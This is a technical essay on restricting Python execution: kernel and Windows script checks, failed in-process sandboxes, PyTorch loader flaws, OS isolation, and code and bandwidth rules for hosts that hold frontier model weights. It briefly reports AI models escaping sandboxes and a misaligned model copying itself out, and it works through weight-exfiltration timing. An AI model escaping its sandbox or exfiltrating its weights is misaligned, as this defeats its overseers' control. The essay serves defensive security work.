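In *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a user asked whether standard Python could support the new settings. The reply was that this was not currently being considered, because including the checks would imply a promise of complete security "which we're not staffed to promise", though the developers would add or fix audit hooks where something was missing. The only progress the user had found in other interpreters was an issue opened for Perl, but the user acknowledged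 that there might be more. The thread is later than Linux 6.14, and an interpreter could have gained support since.

CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system, used an earlier form of the check for more than a decade, and its developers adapted Bash, Perl, Python, Java and others to it. ChromeOS changed its C library, the code through which most programs use the system, to refuse to load compiled libraries from noexec parts of the disk. Salaün objected that this bypasses the kernel's decision, so security modules don't apply and the kernel's audit log doesn't record the refusal. Both systems' developers could make these changes because they controlled everything that went into their systems. An organisation that builds its own Python can do the same.

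### Changing a script after the check

A file can change after an interpreter checks it but before the interpreter reads it. Linux stops other processes from opening a compiled program's file for writing while the program runs, but it doesn't do this for a script that an interpreter opens. Script hosts on Windows have the same problem, and they can prevent it by denying other processes write access when they open the file.

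In August 2025, Salaün proposed a Linux flag, O_DENY_WRITE, that would let an interpreter block writes to a file. Brauner, a kernel developer, rejected it. He argued that interpreters should do this work themselves, and that a program able to make arbitrary files unwritable could obstruct other programs and would probably break existing software.

Sarai suggested that interpreters could map the script into memory as a private copy. Lutomirski tried it and found that a later write to the file also changed the supposedly private copy. Hallyn's first test gave the opposite result, but Horn pointed out that Python had buffered the write, so the file hadn't changed yet. Hallyn repeated the test in C and saw the new contents, so mapping the file doesn't close the gap.

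Lutomirski also doubted that a sensible policy would need the flag. If a policy approves everything on a disk that permits execution, an edited script on that disk is still approved. If it approves only files on a read-only disk, nobody can edit them. His argument is weaker for policies that approve a file by its contents, for example by checking a signed hash, because an edited script no longer matches what the organisation approved.

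Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) uses such hashes. It can refuse files whose hash is wrong (appraisal) and keep a list of the hashes of opened files for another machine to inspect (measurement). Sassu, who works on IMA, explained that the measurement list records a violation if an attacker opens a script for writing after the check. It records nothing if the attacker opened the script before the check, because IMA is designed on the assumption that the kernel has already prevented that. He proposed adding the missing test, but IMA would still only report the change to whoever reviews the list and would not stop the script from running.

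Salaün described his proposal as "now abandoned" in the same discussion, and the gap remains for interpreters that rely only on the kernel's check. Keeping approved scripts on a read-only disk avoids it, as does a Python handler that reads the file into memory and checks the hash of that copy. A handler that has the kernel check the file before reading it still has the gap, because the kernel's result applies to the file and not to the copy in memory.

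Lutomirski also objected that the interpreter's request to the kernel doesn't specify the expected file type. An unchanged file approved as a Python script would therefore also pass if Bash tried to run it, with unpredictable results. Salaün replied that the flag only checks whether the kernel would execute the file. The Windows function takes an identifier for the requesting host, so Windows at least has the information to distinguish between interpreters.

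### How code gets into Python

The table shows what each mechanism can do for seven ways of giving code to Python. It assumes that an organisation has attached a native audit hook and a native `open_code` handler before startup. The last column also assumes an interpreter that supports both Linux settings, with both turned on.

| How the code arrives | Audit hook | `open_code` handler | Linux settings |
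|---|---|---|---|
| Script file | Gets compile and exec events; can stop either | Gets the path; can refuse the file | Refused unless the kernel would allow the file to run |
| Imported module | Gets an import event, then usually a compile event | Gets the path; can refuse the file | As for a script file |
| Text on the command line | Gets compile and exec events | Not called | Always refused |
| Standard input | Gets an exec event | Not called | Typed and piped text refused; a redirected file accepted if it passes the check |
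| Notebook cell | Gets compile and exec events | Not called | No effect unless the notebook software also checks them |
| Pickle | Gets an event for each function or class that the pickle looks up | Not called | Not covered, because Python treats the file as data |
| Native extension | Gets an import event, or a ctypes event if a script loads the library that way | Not designed for compiled files | The system's library loader has to make the check |

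A notebook is a document in which a user writes code in separate cells and runs them one at a time. The software sends each cell as text to a running Python process, which compiles and executes it. The row for notebooks follows from how Python handles any text passed to `exec`. The interpreter started from an approved file, and it can't distinguish a cell that a user typed from text that an approved program generated. An administrator who denies interactive code on a Linux machine could therefore leave every notebook there working, unless the notebook software makes its own check.

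Loading a pickle can import modules and call functions named in the file, even though the file contains no Python source. An audit hook can refuse to look up these modules and functions, as spython's does. A program that replaces the standard lookup routine with its own raises no audit event unless its authors add one, so spython doesn't restrict its lookups.

The hook can record or refuse the loading of a native extension, but once loaded, the compiled code doesn't have to raise any events. It can open files and network connections directly through the operating system. Even a machine with a carefully built spython therefore still needs a policy that controls compiled code, which App Control does well on Windows.

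### Standard Python on Windows today

The Python project has discussed AMSI since January 2016, when Riccio (2016) suggested on its issue tracker that CPython use it. Moore (2016), in *[issue26137] [idea] use the Microsoft Antimalware Scan Interface*, strongly objected to anything that would scan his own scripts by default and asked why scanning had to be part of Python when a separate module could do it.

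In the same discussion, Ware (2016) explained that a scan at `exec` would help because encrypted Python malware, like the disguised PowerShell scripts, has to be decrypted before it can run. When someone asked what would stop an attacker from bringing a copy of Python without the scan, Dower (2016) answered that AppLocker would, because it controls which programs can run. The scan and the list of approved programs therefore depend on each other.

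The old tracker shows no change to the issue after April 2022, when the project moved its issues to GitHub. By then, Python 3.8 had provided a compromise. An organisation can send code to AMSI through an audit hook, but by default Python does not send Moore's scripts for scanning.

A standard installation of Python on Windows therefore appears to check neither App Control nor AMSI before running a script. The hooks do nothing until somebody attaches native code to them, and the official releases don't include a program that does so. Python's developers have been reluctant to promise complete enforcement on Linux, so a built-in Windows check seems unlikely soon. An administrator can test a particular version by running an unapproved one-line script that prints a word while an enforced policy covers scripts. If the word appears, that copy of Python isn't applying the policy.

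How Python is installed also affects the rules for the interpreter. According to Python's guide for Windows users, the project now distributes Python through the Python Install Manager, and the `python` command starts the latest installed version, which may change over time. A hash rule would therefore need updating whenever that version changes. A publisher rule could approve the standard interpreter too, even on machines where the organisation wants only its restricted one, so the policy would need another rule to block the standard interpreter there. The guide also mentions several other organisations that distribute Python, and an administrator has to decide about each of their interpreters separately.

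## Restricting Python from inside or isolating it from outside

With a constrained mode for Python, organisations could leave their simpler scripts unapproved, as they can with PowerShell. Programmers have tried to build one several times, but according to Dower every attempt to sandbox CPython has failed. (A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can reach.)

### Python's padded cell

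Early versions of Python included two modules for running untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. Their documentation, *Restricted Execution*, describes a trusted supervisor program that creates a "padded cell" for the untrusted code. Code in the cell can use files and other system resources only through functions that the supervisor provides. These functions keep their usual names, so if the supervisor replaces `open` with a version that refuses to write, the code can still call `open` and gets an error only when it tries to change a file. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the modules to run small programs from web pages.

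The default limits combined an allowlist for modules with a denylist for built-in functions. According to Python's *rexec*, code in the cell could import only 18 approved built-in modules, such as `math` and `time`. It could use all but three built-in functions, because the module's programmers considered the vast majority harmless. They promised to extend the denylist whenever Python gained a new dangerous function. By default, code in the cell could also read any file but not write one, which protects files from damage but not from theft.

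Python's developers disabled both modules in Python 2.3 because of "known and not readily fixable security holes", and removed rexec from Python 3. The documentation suggests running untrusted code in a separate process instead.

### The failure of pysandbox

In 2010 a developer called Tav wrote a small sandbox that hid sensitive parts of Python from untrusted code, and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Victor Stinner thought the idea deserved more work and released his own version, pysandbox, that June. He abandoned it three years later and explained why in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013).

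People on a French Python channel had tested the sandbox through a chat bot that ran any code they sent it. After three months, somebody found a way to alter the table of built-in functions that the sandbox relied on. Stinner blocked the operations involved, but somebody then reached the table by another route. People found more holes seven months later. In a 2013 security contest that targeted pysandbox, participants found two more in less than a day. One exposed the contents of files through an error message, although Stinner had blocked the ordinary ways of opening a file.

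He could fix that hole, but it convinced him that the design was wrong. If a feature unrelated to files can reveal a file, the sandbox is safe only if the whole interpreter is. Two of the main source directories of Python 3.4 held more than 126,000 lines of C code, more than anyone could review for ways out of the sandbox.

The repairs had also made the sandbox nearly useless. Code inside it could not delete a dictionary entry, a routine operation in Python. Stinner concluded that pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`. The project's notice now includes the advice to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

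Part of the trouble may have been specific to pysandbox. *Python jails* (Stinner, 2011) describes its policy as an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for objects' attributes (their data and methods). A dangerous attribute missing from the blocklist therefore stayed accessible, whereas PowerShell's list of permitted types blocks even dangerous types that nobody has thought of. A full allowlist would have been safer but would have made the sandbox even harder to use.

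In the same discussion, Coghlan (2013), another Python developer, wrote that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were those of the operating system, such as SELinux, and that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure inside a process. Tismer (2013) quoted a message in which Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, thanked Stinner for publishing a negative result. Tismer added that he had been about to use pysandbox in production when he noticed its flaws.

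### Why PowerShell can be constrained

In PEP 578, Dower traced the failures to the fact that Python itself needs the abilities a sandbox has to take away from untrusted code. His example is turning text into runnable code. Removing this ability completely stops Python from importing modules from their source files, but if the sandbox keeps it for Python's own use, untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach it. Ordinary libraries also depend on it. The standard `dataclasses` module, which saves programmers from writing repetitive classes, generates source text and executes it.

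PowerShell has this conflict too, in a milder form. Microsoft could force everything that passes through Invoke-Expression into constrained mode because approved modules can usually work without that command. PowerShell's commands also do much useful work for callers that never use .NET objects directly. In the disk-space script, only the rounding failed. An approved command did the privileged work of querying Windows about the disk and returned the result to the constrained script.

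A Python version of that script might look like this:

```python
import shutil
free = shutil.disk_usage("C:\\").free / 2**30
print(f"Free space on C: {free:.1f} GB")
```

The privileged work here also happens inside a library, `shutil`. But a Python script that imports a module can normally read everything in it, including any other modules it imports, so approving `shutil` comes close to approving all of those too. Under a policy, PowerShell makes module authors list their public commands by name and hides the rest. Python has conventions for marking things private but does not enforce them.

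Numerical work widens the difference, because a Python program that trains or runs a model mostly calls compiled code in libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, and its arrays are objects defined by those libraries. An allowlist of types would have to include them to be useful, but allowing NumPy's array also allows its methods, one of which writes the array straight to a file. PyTorch can also load more compiled extensions, which researchers use to add their own fast operations. A mode strict enough to close these routes would stop the programs that people install Python to run, while a looser one would let hostile code call a very large body of C and C++ that its programmers never prepared for hostile callers.

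Microsoft's approved commands are also compiled code, and the ScheduledJob flaw showed that they can let constrained code escape its restrictions. The difference is one of degree. PowerShell's commands usually take text and numbers, and they come from Microsoft, which also maintains the constrained mode and fixes its failures.

During the pysandbox discussion, Glenn Linderman, whom Coghlan quoted, suggested that a restricted subset of Python with a compiler to check it might still be a useful language. It might be useful for arithmetic or text handling, such as formulas in a configuration file, but an organisation would still need full Python for everything else.

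### A narrow success: loading model files

PyTorch has made a type allowlist work for one job, loading saved models. It saves models as pickles by default, and a pickle can call functions as it loads, so opening a stranger's model with an ordinary pickle loader may run the stranger's code.

A PyTorch file is a ZIP archive with two main parts. The numbers are in separate data files, and a small pickle describes how to assemble them into tensors, PyTorch's arrays. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains the restricted way of reading it, an option called `weights_only`:

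1. PyTorch reads the pickle with its own loader instead of Python's.
2. When the pickle names a function or class, the loader looks for it on a list of permitted ones.
3. If the name is on the list, the loader calls the function or builds the object. It never imports a module because a file asks for it.
4. If the name is missing, loading stops with an error that identifies it.

The list can be short because a saved model needs few kinds of data. According to PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the change that introduced the option, the list first covered simple values such as numbers and text, a few kinds of container, and PyTorch's own tensors, parameters and storage. The option was off by default until version 2.6 and has been on by default since.

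A programmer can still turn the restriction off, and PyTorch recommends doing so for old files that contain a whole model object rather than just its numbers. The error message in step 4 also includes instructions for loading the file without restrictions, with a warning to do so only if the source is trustworthy. An environment variable can turn the restriction off for every call that doesn't state a choice, so the default is reliable only if everyone who can set that variable can be trusted.

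#### Two flaws in the restricted loader

Ji'an Zhou showed that a file could run code even through the restricted loader. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an advisory of 18 April, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and lists it as affecting every version before 2.6.0, which fixed it. The flaw put careful users at particular risk because, as Zhou pointed out in text reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), people who knew that unrestricted loading was unsafe used `weights_only` for protection.

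PyTorch added the option's limits to its documentation in October 2025. The option doesn't guard against files that exhaust the machine's resources. Its developers try to prevent memory corruption, in which a program overwrites parts of its own memory that it shouldn't change, but they don't guarantee that they will succeed. Even a file that loads cleanly can contain unexpected values that cause corruption when other code uses them later.

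The second flaw, in January 2026, was of the kind this statement had described. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), which also credits Zhou, reports that the restricted loader did not properly check some of the instructions and sizes in a file. If an attacker got somebody to load a malicious file, it could corrupt memory and possibly run code in the process that loaded it. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) includes an assessment from three days later, in which CISA, the US cyber security agency, listed no exploitation.

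An allowlist alone could not have prevented the second flaw. The list determines which objects a file may create, but the compiled code that creates them must also be correct. Protection therefore also depends on updates, which can be slow. In June 2026, the Linux distribution Debian still marked the PyTorch packages in two of its releases as vulnerable to the 2026 flaw. One was version 2.6.0, which fixes the first flaw but not the second.

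I would still call the option a success, since it replaced a format that could run code by design with one that does so only through a bug. The success is narrow because the loader only protects a process from a file. A Python script in the same process can read the file without the loader and do anything with its contents.

### Limiting the whole process

Stinner's last design for pysandbox moved the untrusted code into a separate process. PyPy, another implementation of Python, went further. Its sandboxed version runs any Python code but performs no input or output itself. It sends each request through a pipe to an outer program, which, according to PyPy, allows, refuses or reinterprets it. An attacker who controls everything inside the Python process still can't open a file unless the outer program allows it.

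This moves the difficulty into the outer program's policy, which Stinner had heard was very hard to write. Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, agreed that PyPy's sandbox by default passes all system access through the host application. He compared it with Fedora Linux's sandbox tool, which denies everything until somebody grants access. An administrator still has to work out what a program needs, but that is a far smaller task than working out what the Python language can do.

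Windows and Linux already make such decisions whenever a program asks for a file or a connection. Microsoft's *Sandboxing Python with Win32 App Isolation* (2024) shows this with an unmodified copy of Python 3.12.2. Its author packaged the interpreter so that Windows ran it in an AppContainer, an environment that starts with very few permissions. He then tried several ways out:

- A script that fetched a web page failed, because the package had no network permission.
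- Writing to a file outside the permitted area produced a prompt, and clicking "No" stopped it.
- Calling the Windows interface directly through `ctypes` failed in the same way.
- Starting PowerShell to read the file didn't help either.
- Importing a module from another folder needed permission to read that folder.

Windows refused the request regardless of which Python feature had produced it, so it did not need to analyze the Python code. Microsoft used the prompts only for the demonstration. A server would omit them, and Windows would refuse any access the administrator had not granted. The administrator can grant access by putting modules inside the package, placing files in folders reserved for the application or its publisher, or changing the permissions on particular files.

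### What each kind of isolation leaves reachable

Microsoft's servicing criteria list three kinds of isolation as boundaries, so Microsoft intends to fix serious flaws that let code cross them. The table also includes a fourth arrangement that people often mistake for a boundary.

| Isolation | What it should stop | What Python can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Unauthorised access to another user's code and data | Files open to all users, usually the network, and anything else the account may use |
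| AppContainer | Access to code and data outside the sandbox, except what its capabilities allow | Whatever the administrator granted, some readable files, the keyboard and the mouse |
| Hyper-V virtual machine | Access to the code and data of another virtual machine | Everything inside the machine, and any network or folder connected to it |
| Windows Server Container | Microsoft does not treat it as a robust boundary | The kernel that it shares with the host |

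**A separate account** is the simplest way to isolate Python. If Python runs under its own account, Windows keeps it out of the user's Documents folder, as it does other users. The account must not have administrator rights, because an administrator could turn this protection off.

**An AppContainer** adds limits within one user's account. According to Microsoft, Windows combines the user's identity with the application's, so the application can't use the user's credentials to access resources elsewhere. It also can't interfere with other applications' processes or windows. Reading is less restricted than writing, which matters if the concern is theft, so an administrator should check what the container can read.

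Finding the permissions an application needs resembles an App Control audit. Microsoft's *Win32 app isolation* describes a profiling tool that runs the application, allows actions it lacks permission for, and records which permissions it would have needed. As with audit mode, the list will be incomplete if the trial misses a month-end job, and too long if hostile code runs during the trial and the administrator accepts every entry.

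**A virtual machine** runs its own copy of the operating system. Processes in an AppContainer or a separate account share the Windows kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in that kernel could let them out. Code that compromises a virtual machine's kernel must still get through the hypervisor, the layer that runs the machines. Dower advised either running unrestricted Python with at least this much isolation or preventing unauthorised code from starting. Windows Sandbox, a desktop built on the same technology as Hyper-V, permanently deletes its contents when the user closes it. Hyper-V Isolated Containers count as virtual machines for servicing, but the ordinary Windows Server Containers in the table do not.

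Microsoft now offers several of these strengths of isolation through one tool. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, for programs in which an AI model writes and runs code. Such code is new for each request, so nobody can approve it in advance. Instead, a developer specifies what the code may reach, and Windows enforces those limits. The lightest option confines a process to certain files and network domains, and GitHub's command-line coding assistant already uses it. A stronger option runs the agent in its own logon session under its own account, which keeps it away from the user's desktop and clipboard and separates its actions from the user's in the logs. Microsoft plans to add small virtual machines for riskier work, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

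#### The spreadsheet again

On the example laptop, an approved Python interpreter ran an unapproved script that copied a spreadsheet to a shared folder. If the interpreter had run under a separate account, Windows would have refused to open the user's Documents folder. In an AppContainer with no permissions, Windows would have blocked access to both the spreadsheet and the network. A virtual machine would not have contained the spreadsheet unless somebody had shared the Documents folder with it. The script would have started in all three cases, since isolation doesn't check whether a script is approved.

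If the user's job is to run Python reports on those spreadsheets, the administrator has to let Python read them. Every script that Python runs under the same permissions can then read them too, and only the lack of network permission keeps the data on the laptop. Permissions that are harmless individually can allow theft in combination, so the administrator has to review them together.

Isolation also changes which failures Microsoft would intend to fix. Microsoft excludes unapproved scripts that run in approved Python. But if Python in an AppContainer opened a file that its permissions did not cover, it would have crossed a security boundary, and Microsoft would intend to fix the flaw if it was serious. If Python could open the file because the administrator had granted too much access, Microsoft would have nothing to fix.

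### The case for limits inside the language

Google had a reasonable use for a weak sandbox in App Engine, its service for running customers' programs. Stinner found seven vulnerabilities in an hour in the Python sandbox that Google had published for the service. When he reported them, Google replied that he had misunderstood the sandbox's purpose (Stinner, 2010, *Challenge*). The real sandbox was in the operating system. The published one only imitated it so that developers could find out on their own computers what would fail after deployment, and a hole in it exposed nothing on Google's servers.

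Limits inside the language can also prevent accidents. A team that removes `os.system` from its production Python stops a careless programmer from using it to pass a customer's text to the command shell. These limits also help reveal suspicious activity. If no approved program ever looks up a function while loading a pickle, a single refused lookup in the audit log is worth investigating, even if an attacker could have bypassed the restriction.

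Dower accepted that audit hooks make some sandboxing possible, but warned that early prevention generally drives attackers towards approaches that are harder to detect. This is a good reason to hesitate before blocking an operation that an intruder could easily do more quietly. The objection is weaker when the process already runs inside an AppContainer or a virtual machine, because the quieter approach is still subject to those outer restrictions.

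The greater danger is that people mistake a restriction inside Python for isolation from outside. Several companies asked Stinner about using pysandbox in production on their web applications, and Tismer nearly used it in production. A team that adopts such a restriction should decide what else would stop the code if the restriction failed, and test that other protection with the restriction switched off.

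## Setting Python rules for hosts that hold frontier model weights

Isolation keeps a Python process away from everything it doesn't need for its work, but on a weight host, a machine where a process can read a frontier AI model's weights in usable form, the work requires the weights. A virtual machine can protect the rest of the company from that process, but the most valuable files are in there with it. The organisation therefore has to decide which code may run next to the weights and how much data may leave.

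### Finding the processes that read weights

These decisions are easier to make for one process at a time than for a whole data centre. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) names five settings where models need protection from theft: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, service to outside customers, and installations run by another organisation. A search through all five is likely to turn up more than the obvious programs. A conversion job may rewrite the weights in a smaller number format, an evaluation script may load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every night, and somebody may have left a notebook attached to a training machine. A monitoring agent with administrator rights also belongs on the list of processes, even if it never opens a weight file, because it can read the memory of a process that has.

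For each process, the organisation then asks:

1. Does it need the weights, or only the model's answers? An evaluation script that sends questions and scores the replies can run on another machine and call the model over the network.
2. How often does its code change?
3. Does it need a general interpreter, one that runs whatever program it receives, or would a compiled program do the same job?
4. Who can start it, and who controls its inputs?

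Moving out the processes that need only answers shortens the list. The rest of the answers sort the hosts:

| Host | How often the code changes | Rule for Python | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | With each release | No interpreter, or a fixed entry point with signed code | The serving process only |
| Training | Between reviewed versions | A fixed entry point with signed code | The training job, while it runs |
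| Interactive research | Every few minutes | Any code | None; researchers query the model through an interface |

A serving host answers users' requests with code that changes only between releases, so it has the least need for an interpreter. A company can write its server in a compiled language and remove both Python and the command shell, but this takes a lot of work if the existing server depends on PyTorch. The fallback is to use a fixed entry point and replace the standard Python executable with a launcher like spython.

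Engineers revise training code often, but they can start each run from a reviewed version. Their build system signs the program together with all its libraries, and the host starts only that bundle. The signature should also cover any configuration file that can name a module to import or a function to call, because editing the file can change which code runs.

Interactive research is different because nobody can review code that a researcher writes, runs and discards within a minute. Researchers can use an ordinary notebook for small or openly published models and send requests to the large model through a service on the serving hosts.

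Interpretability research fits these rules badly because researchers need the values a model computes internally, not only its final answer. One solution is to offer reviewed operations on the weight host, such as returning the average value of one layer over a batch of inputs. The researcher chooses the inputs and the layer but can't supply code. The host also has to limit how much it returns, since enough internal values could help somebody reconstruct part of the model.

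Debugging is also awkward. When a training run goes wrong, engineers want to attach a notebook to the live job, which would let them run arbitrary code where the weights are readable. They can freely examine a copy of the job with random weights, and many memory and speed faults will also appear there. Faults that appear only with the real weights need a reviewed diagnostic tool and will take longer to find.

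### Approving code and granting access are separate decisions

A signature on a script shows that somebody approved the file, but not who should run it, on which weights, or where the output should go.

Suppose a company signs a bug-free Python tool that copies checkpoints between storage systems, taking the source and destination as arguments. An employee who wants to steal the model, or an outsider who has stolen an engineer's account, can run it with a destination of their own. The code passes every check because nobody has changed it.

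An AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps, needs an approved program to run any experiments it writes. That program passes text from the model to Python's `exec`, and its signature doesn't cover the text, which is new each time. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat yet, but they expect defences against hostile states to address much of it.

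The person who approves code should therefore not be the person who grants access to weights. An engineering reviewer can approve the copying tool, and a custodian of the weights can grant one account the right to copy one checkpoint with it, to one destination, until a given date. The organisation can enforce this by encrypting the weights and having a separate key service release the key only to a process with such a grant. Signed code without a grant then can't decrypt the weights. A stolen account with a grant can run only the signed tool, and only for the approved destination.

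Two people should have to approve the most sensitive grants. In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its security controls. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most highly vetted group.

Neither decision helps once an attacker gets inside a process that has both an approval and a grant.

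### Copying one terabyte through approved Python

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A Linux serving host stores the model weights in a single one-terabyte file, which is modest given RAND's 2024 estimate that frontier models already needed terabytes of storage. The host runs an approved Python program that has loaded the weights into memory and is answering requests. The organisation has installed a native audit hook and a handler that checks script files.

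An attacker exploits a flaw in a library that processes requests and runs his own Python code inside the program that uses it. He wants to send the weights to another computer.

| Control | What it can detect | Effect on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved programs | An approved interpreter that started days ago | None |
| Checks on script files | Nothing, because the attacker's code was never in a file | None |
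| Audit hook | Text that Python compiles, and new network connections | A log entry, or a refusal if somebody wrote a rule for the event |
| File permissions | A process reading weights that it may read | None |
| Grant of access to the weights | A valid grant from when the service started | None |
| Network rule that allows only the company's gateway | An attempt to connect anywhere else | Blocks the direct route, but not data hidden in replies |
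| Cap on outgoing data | The total volume leaving | Sets a minimum time for the copy |

The audit hook is the only control inside the process that might detect anything, and it misses a lot. Opening a file raises an event, but reading weights already in memory doesn't, and compiled code can avoid raising events altogether.

Unlike the other controls, the cap on outbound traffic doesn't depend on recognising the attack. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever route they used. Copying 1 terabyte of weights would take about 93 days at a cap of 1 megabit per second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Without a cap, a connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry the same data in about 13 minutes.

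Those times assume that the attacker copies the whole file through one capped connection. Changing the assumptions changes them a great deal:

| Case | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 93 days | 22 hours |
| The file compressed to a quarter of its size | 23 days | 5.6 hours |
| The whole file, split between 50 hosts with a cap each | 1.9 days | 27 minutes |
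| A smaller model of 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, but it is also the reason for the compressed case. A thief can shrink the weights before sending them, so the organisation shouldn't treat the upload time for the full file as a minimum. The 50-host case shows why the cap should be at the boundary around all the weight hosts and not on each machine. The cap also has to be in separate hardware, because code that controls a host could change a limit set in its software.

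Limiting the copying speed helps only if somebody notices the copying. If an alarm sounds when the copying starts and staff cut the connection four hours later, an attacker copying at 100 megabits per second has 180 gigabytes, or 18% of the file. At 1 megabit per second, the attacker has 1.8 gigabytes, or less than 0.2%. Neither is a working model, although RAND points out that the structure of the weights may reveal the model's architecture. If nobody notices for three months, the 1-megabit cap has only delayed the theft.

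#### How low can the cap go?

The same connection carries the replies to legitimate users. If each user receives 40 words a second, at six bytes a word, each reply uses 1,920 bits per second. Ignoring network overhead, a cap of 1 megabit per second then allows replies to about 520 users at once, and 100 megabits per second allows about 52,000. The lower cap would constrain a popular service but might easily be enough for an internal research model.

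*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a way to lower the outbound bandwidth limit, because text compresses far better than weights do. If compression cut replies to a fifth of their size, a service that needed 100 megabits per second would need 20, and copying the uncompressed weights would take 4.6 days instead of 22 hours. The paper also suggests going further for the most capable models, which would answer only short questions from a weaker model that writes the full text for the user.

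*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. The attacker in the example could then send data out only by hiding it in replies to requests that he or an accomplice had sent. Those requests would come from accounts that the company can identify and suspend.

The cap can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. It also can't stop sabotage, because an attacker who runs code in a training process could alter the model without sending anything out. The risk of sabotage is the main reason to keep strict rules for code even where the cap is low.

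### What published guidance requires

RAND's 2024 study sorted protections into five security levels, according to the attackers they should stop. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, and the later standards for weight security have borrowed its vocabulary. The parts that bear on code are these:

- Security Level 3 is for criminal groups and insiders. Authorised people reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder, and any code that touches the weights uses as little outside code as possible.
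- Security Level 4 is for the ordinary operations of leading state hackers. It adds strict application allowlisting, "especially for sandboxes", and limits on output rate that hardware enforces.
- Security Level 5 is for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It keeps weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

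RAND's overview tables for the levels don't mention Python or interpreters. A company could satisfy the wording on allowlisting by approving the Python executable, which would let every script run. The Level 3 requirement for minimal code is the better argument against a general interpreter on a weight host, because an interpreter with its usual libraries is a very large amount of code. At Level 4, RAND suggests the limited interfaces of a Chromebook as a model for reducing what attackers can reach. The developers of ChromeOS, the Chromebook's operating system, removed as many interpreters as they could, though RAND doesn't mention this there.

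#### The draft standard for Level 5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft (version 0.1, March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that they don't necessarily endorse the contents. Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, has separately proposed a national programme to reach the same level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

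The draft puts every system with direct access to the most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connection. All training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work that needs the weights happens there. The enclaves allow only software the organisation has tested and signed, and the draft bans interactive coding environments from them.

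Researchers can still run unreviewed code in the larger network. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run many of the experiments there, in physical or virtual machines with few privileges. They also suggest that the most capable model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, and that less capable models outside the enclave could write the code. This setup is close to the rule for research hosts in the table above, but it also cuts the research machines off from the internet.

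The draft's rule on authorised software doesn't mention interpreters, and it lets organisations choose whether to list scripts separately. Since the rule requires testing and signing for all code, a signed interpreter that accepts unsigned text would break it, but a company that read "software programs" to mean executable files could miss this. Adding a sentence about interpreters would make the requirement clear.

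Thiergart and colleagues also extend signing to the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. They consider signing each operation insufficient, because an attacker might combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. They suggest having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or joining operations into larger units that are verified as a whole. The draft's open questions include whether either method is practical for training and interpretability work, and where to set the bandwidth cap, which depends on the attacker and the size of the model.

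#### Anthropic's documents

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Standard protections in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include two-party authorisation, allowlisting of binaries (compiled program files) on endpoints (usually staff computers), and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold weights.

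Neither list of controls mentions interpreters, and a list of approved binaries, on its own, leaves scripts unchecked. Anthropic may well have other controls for scripts among the hundred, but these descriptions don't show whether it does. The bandwidth limits are stronger evidence that the weights are protected, because they apply whatever language the attacker uses.

Anthropic has since moved to version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first Risk Report under that version has a section on notable security controls, where a statement about interpreters would naturally belong. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of models among its aims. A more recent entry in *Previous goals* marks a goal as completed on 6 October 2026, but that goal concerned testing safeguards against misuse, not the security of weights.

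### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best public example of a serving host with fixed code is probably Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute*, the original 2024 description, sets out a design to protect users' data, even from Apple's own staff. Protecting weights was not the stated purpose, but an outsider who can't run code on the server can't easily use it to copy the model either.

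Each server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed for that machine, and a separate security processor loads the list so that nothing can change it while the server runs. Apple left out remote shells, interactive debugging and general-purpose logging. It used Swift, a compiled language, for the servers' new machine-learning system and for the parts that control inference and hand out the work.

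Apple also prevents just-in-time compilation, in which a program creates new machine code while it runs. This alone wouldn't stop a Python interpreter signed by Apple from running new scripts. The standard interpreter turns a script into bytecode, which the processor treats as data, and runs it with existing machine code. The choice of Swift and the removal of shells suggest that there is no general interpreter, but the 2024 description doesn't mention interpreters.

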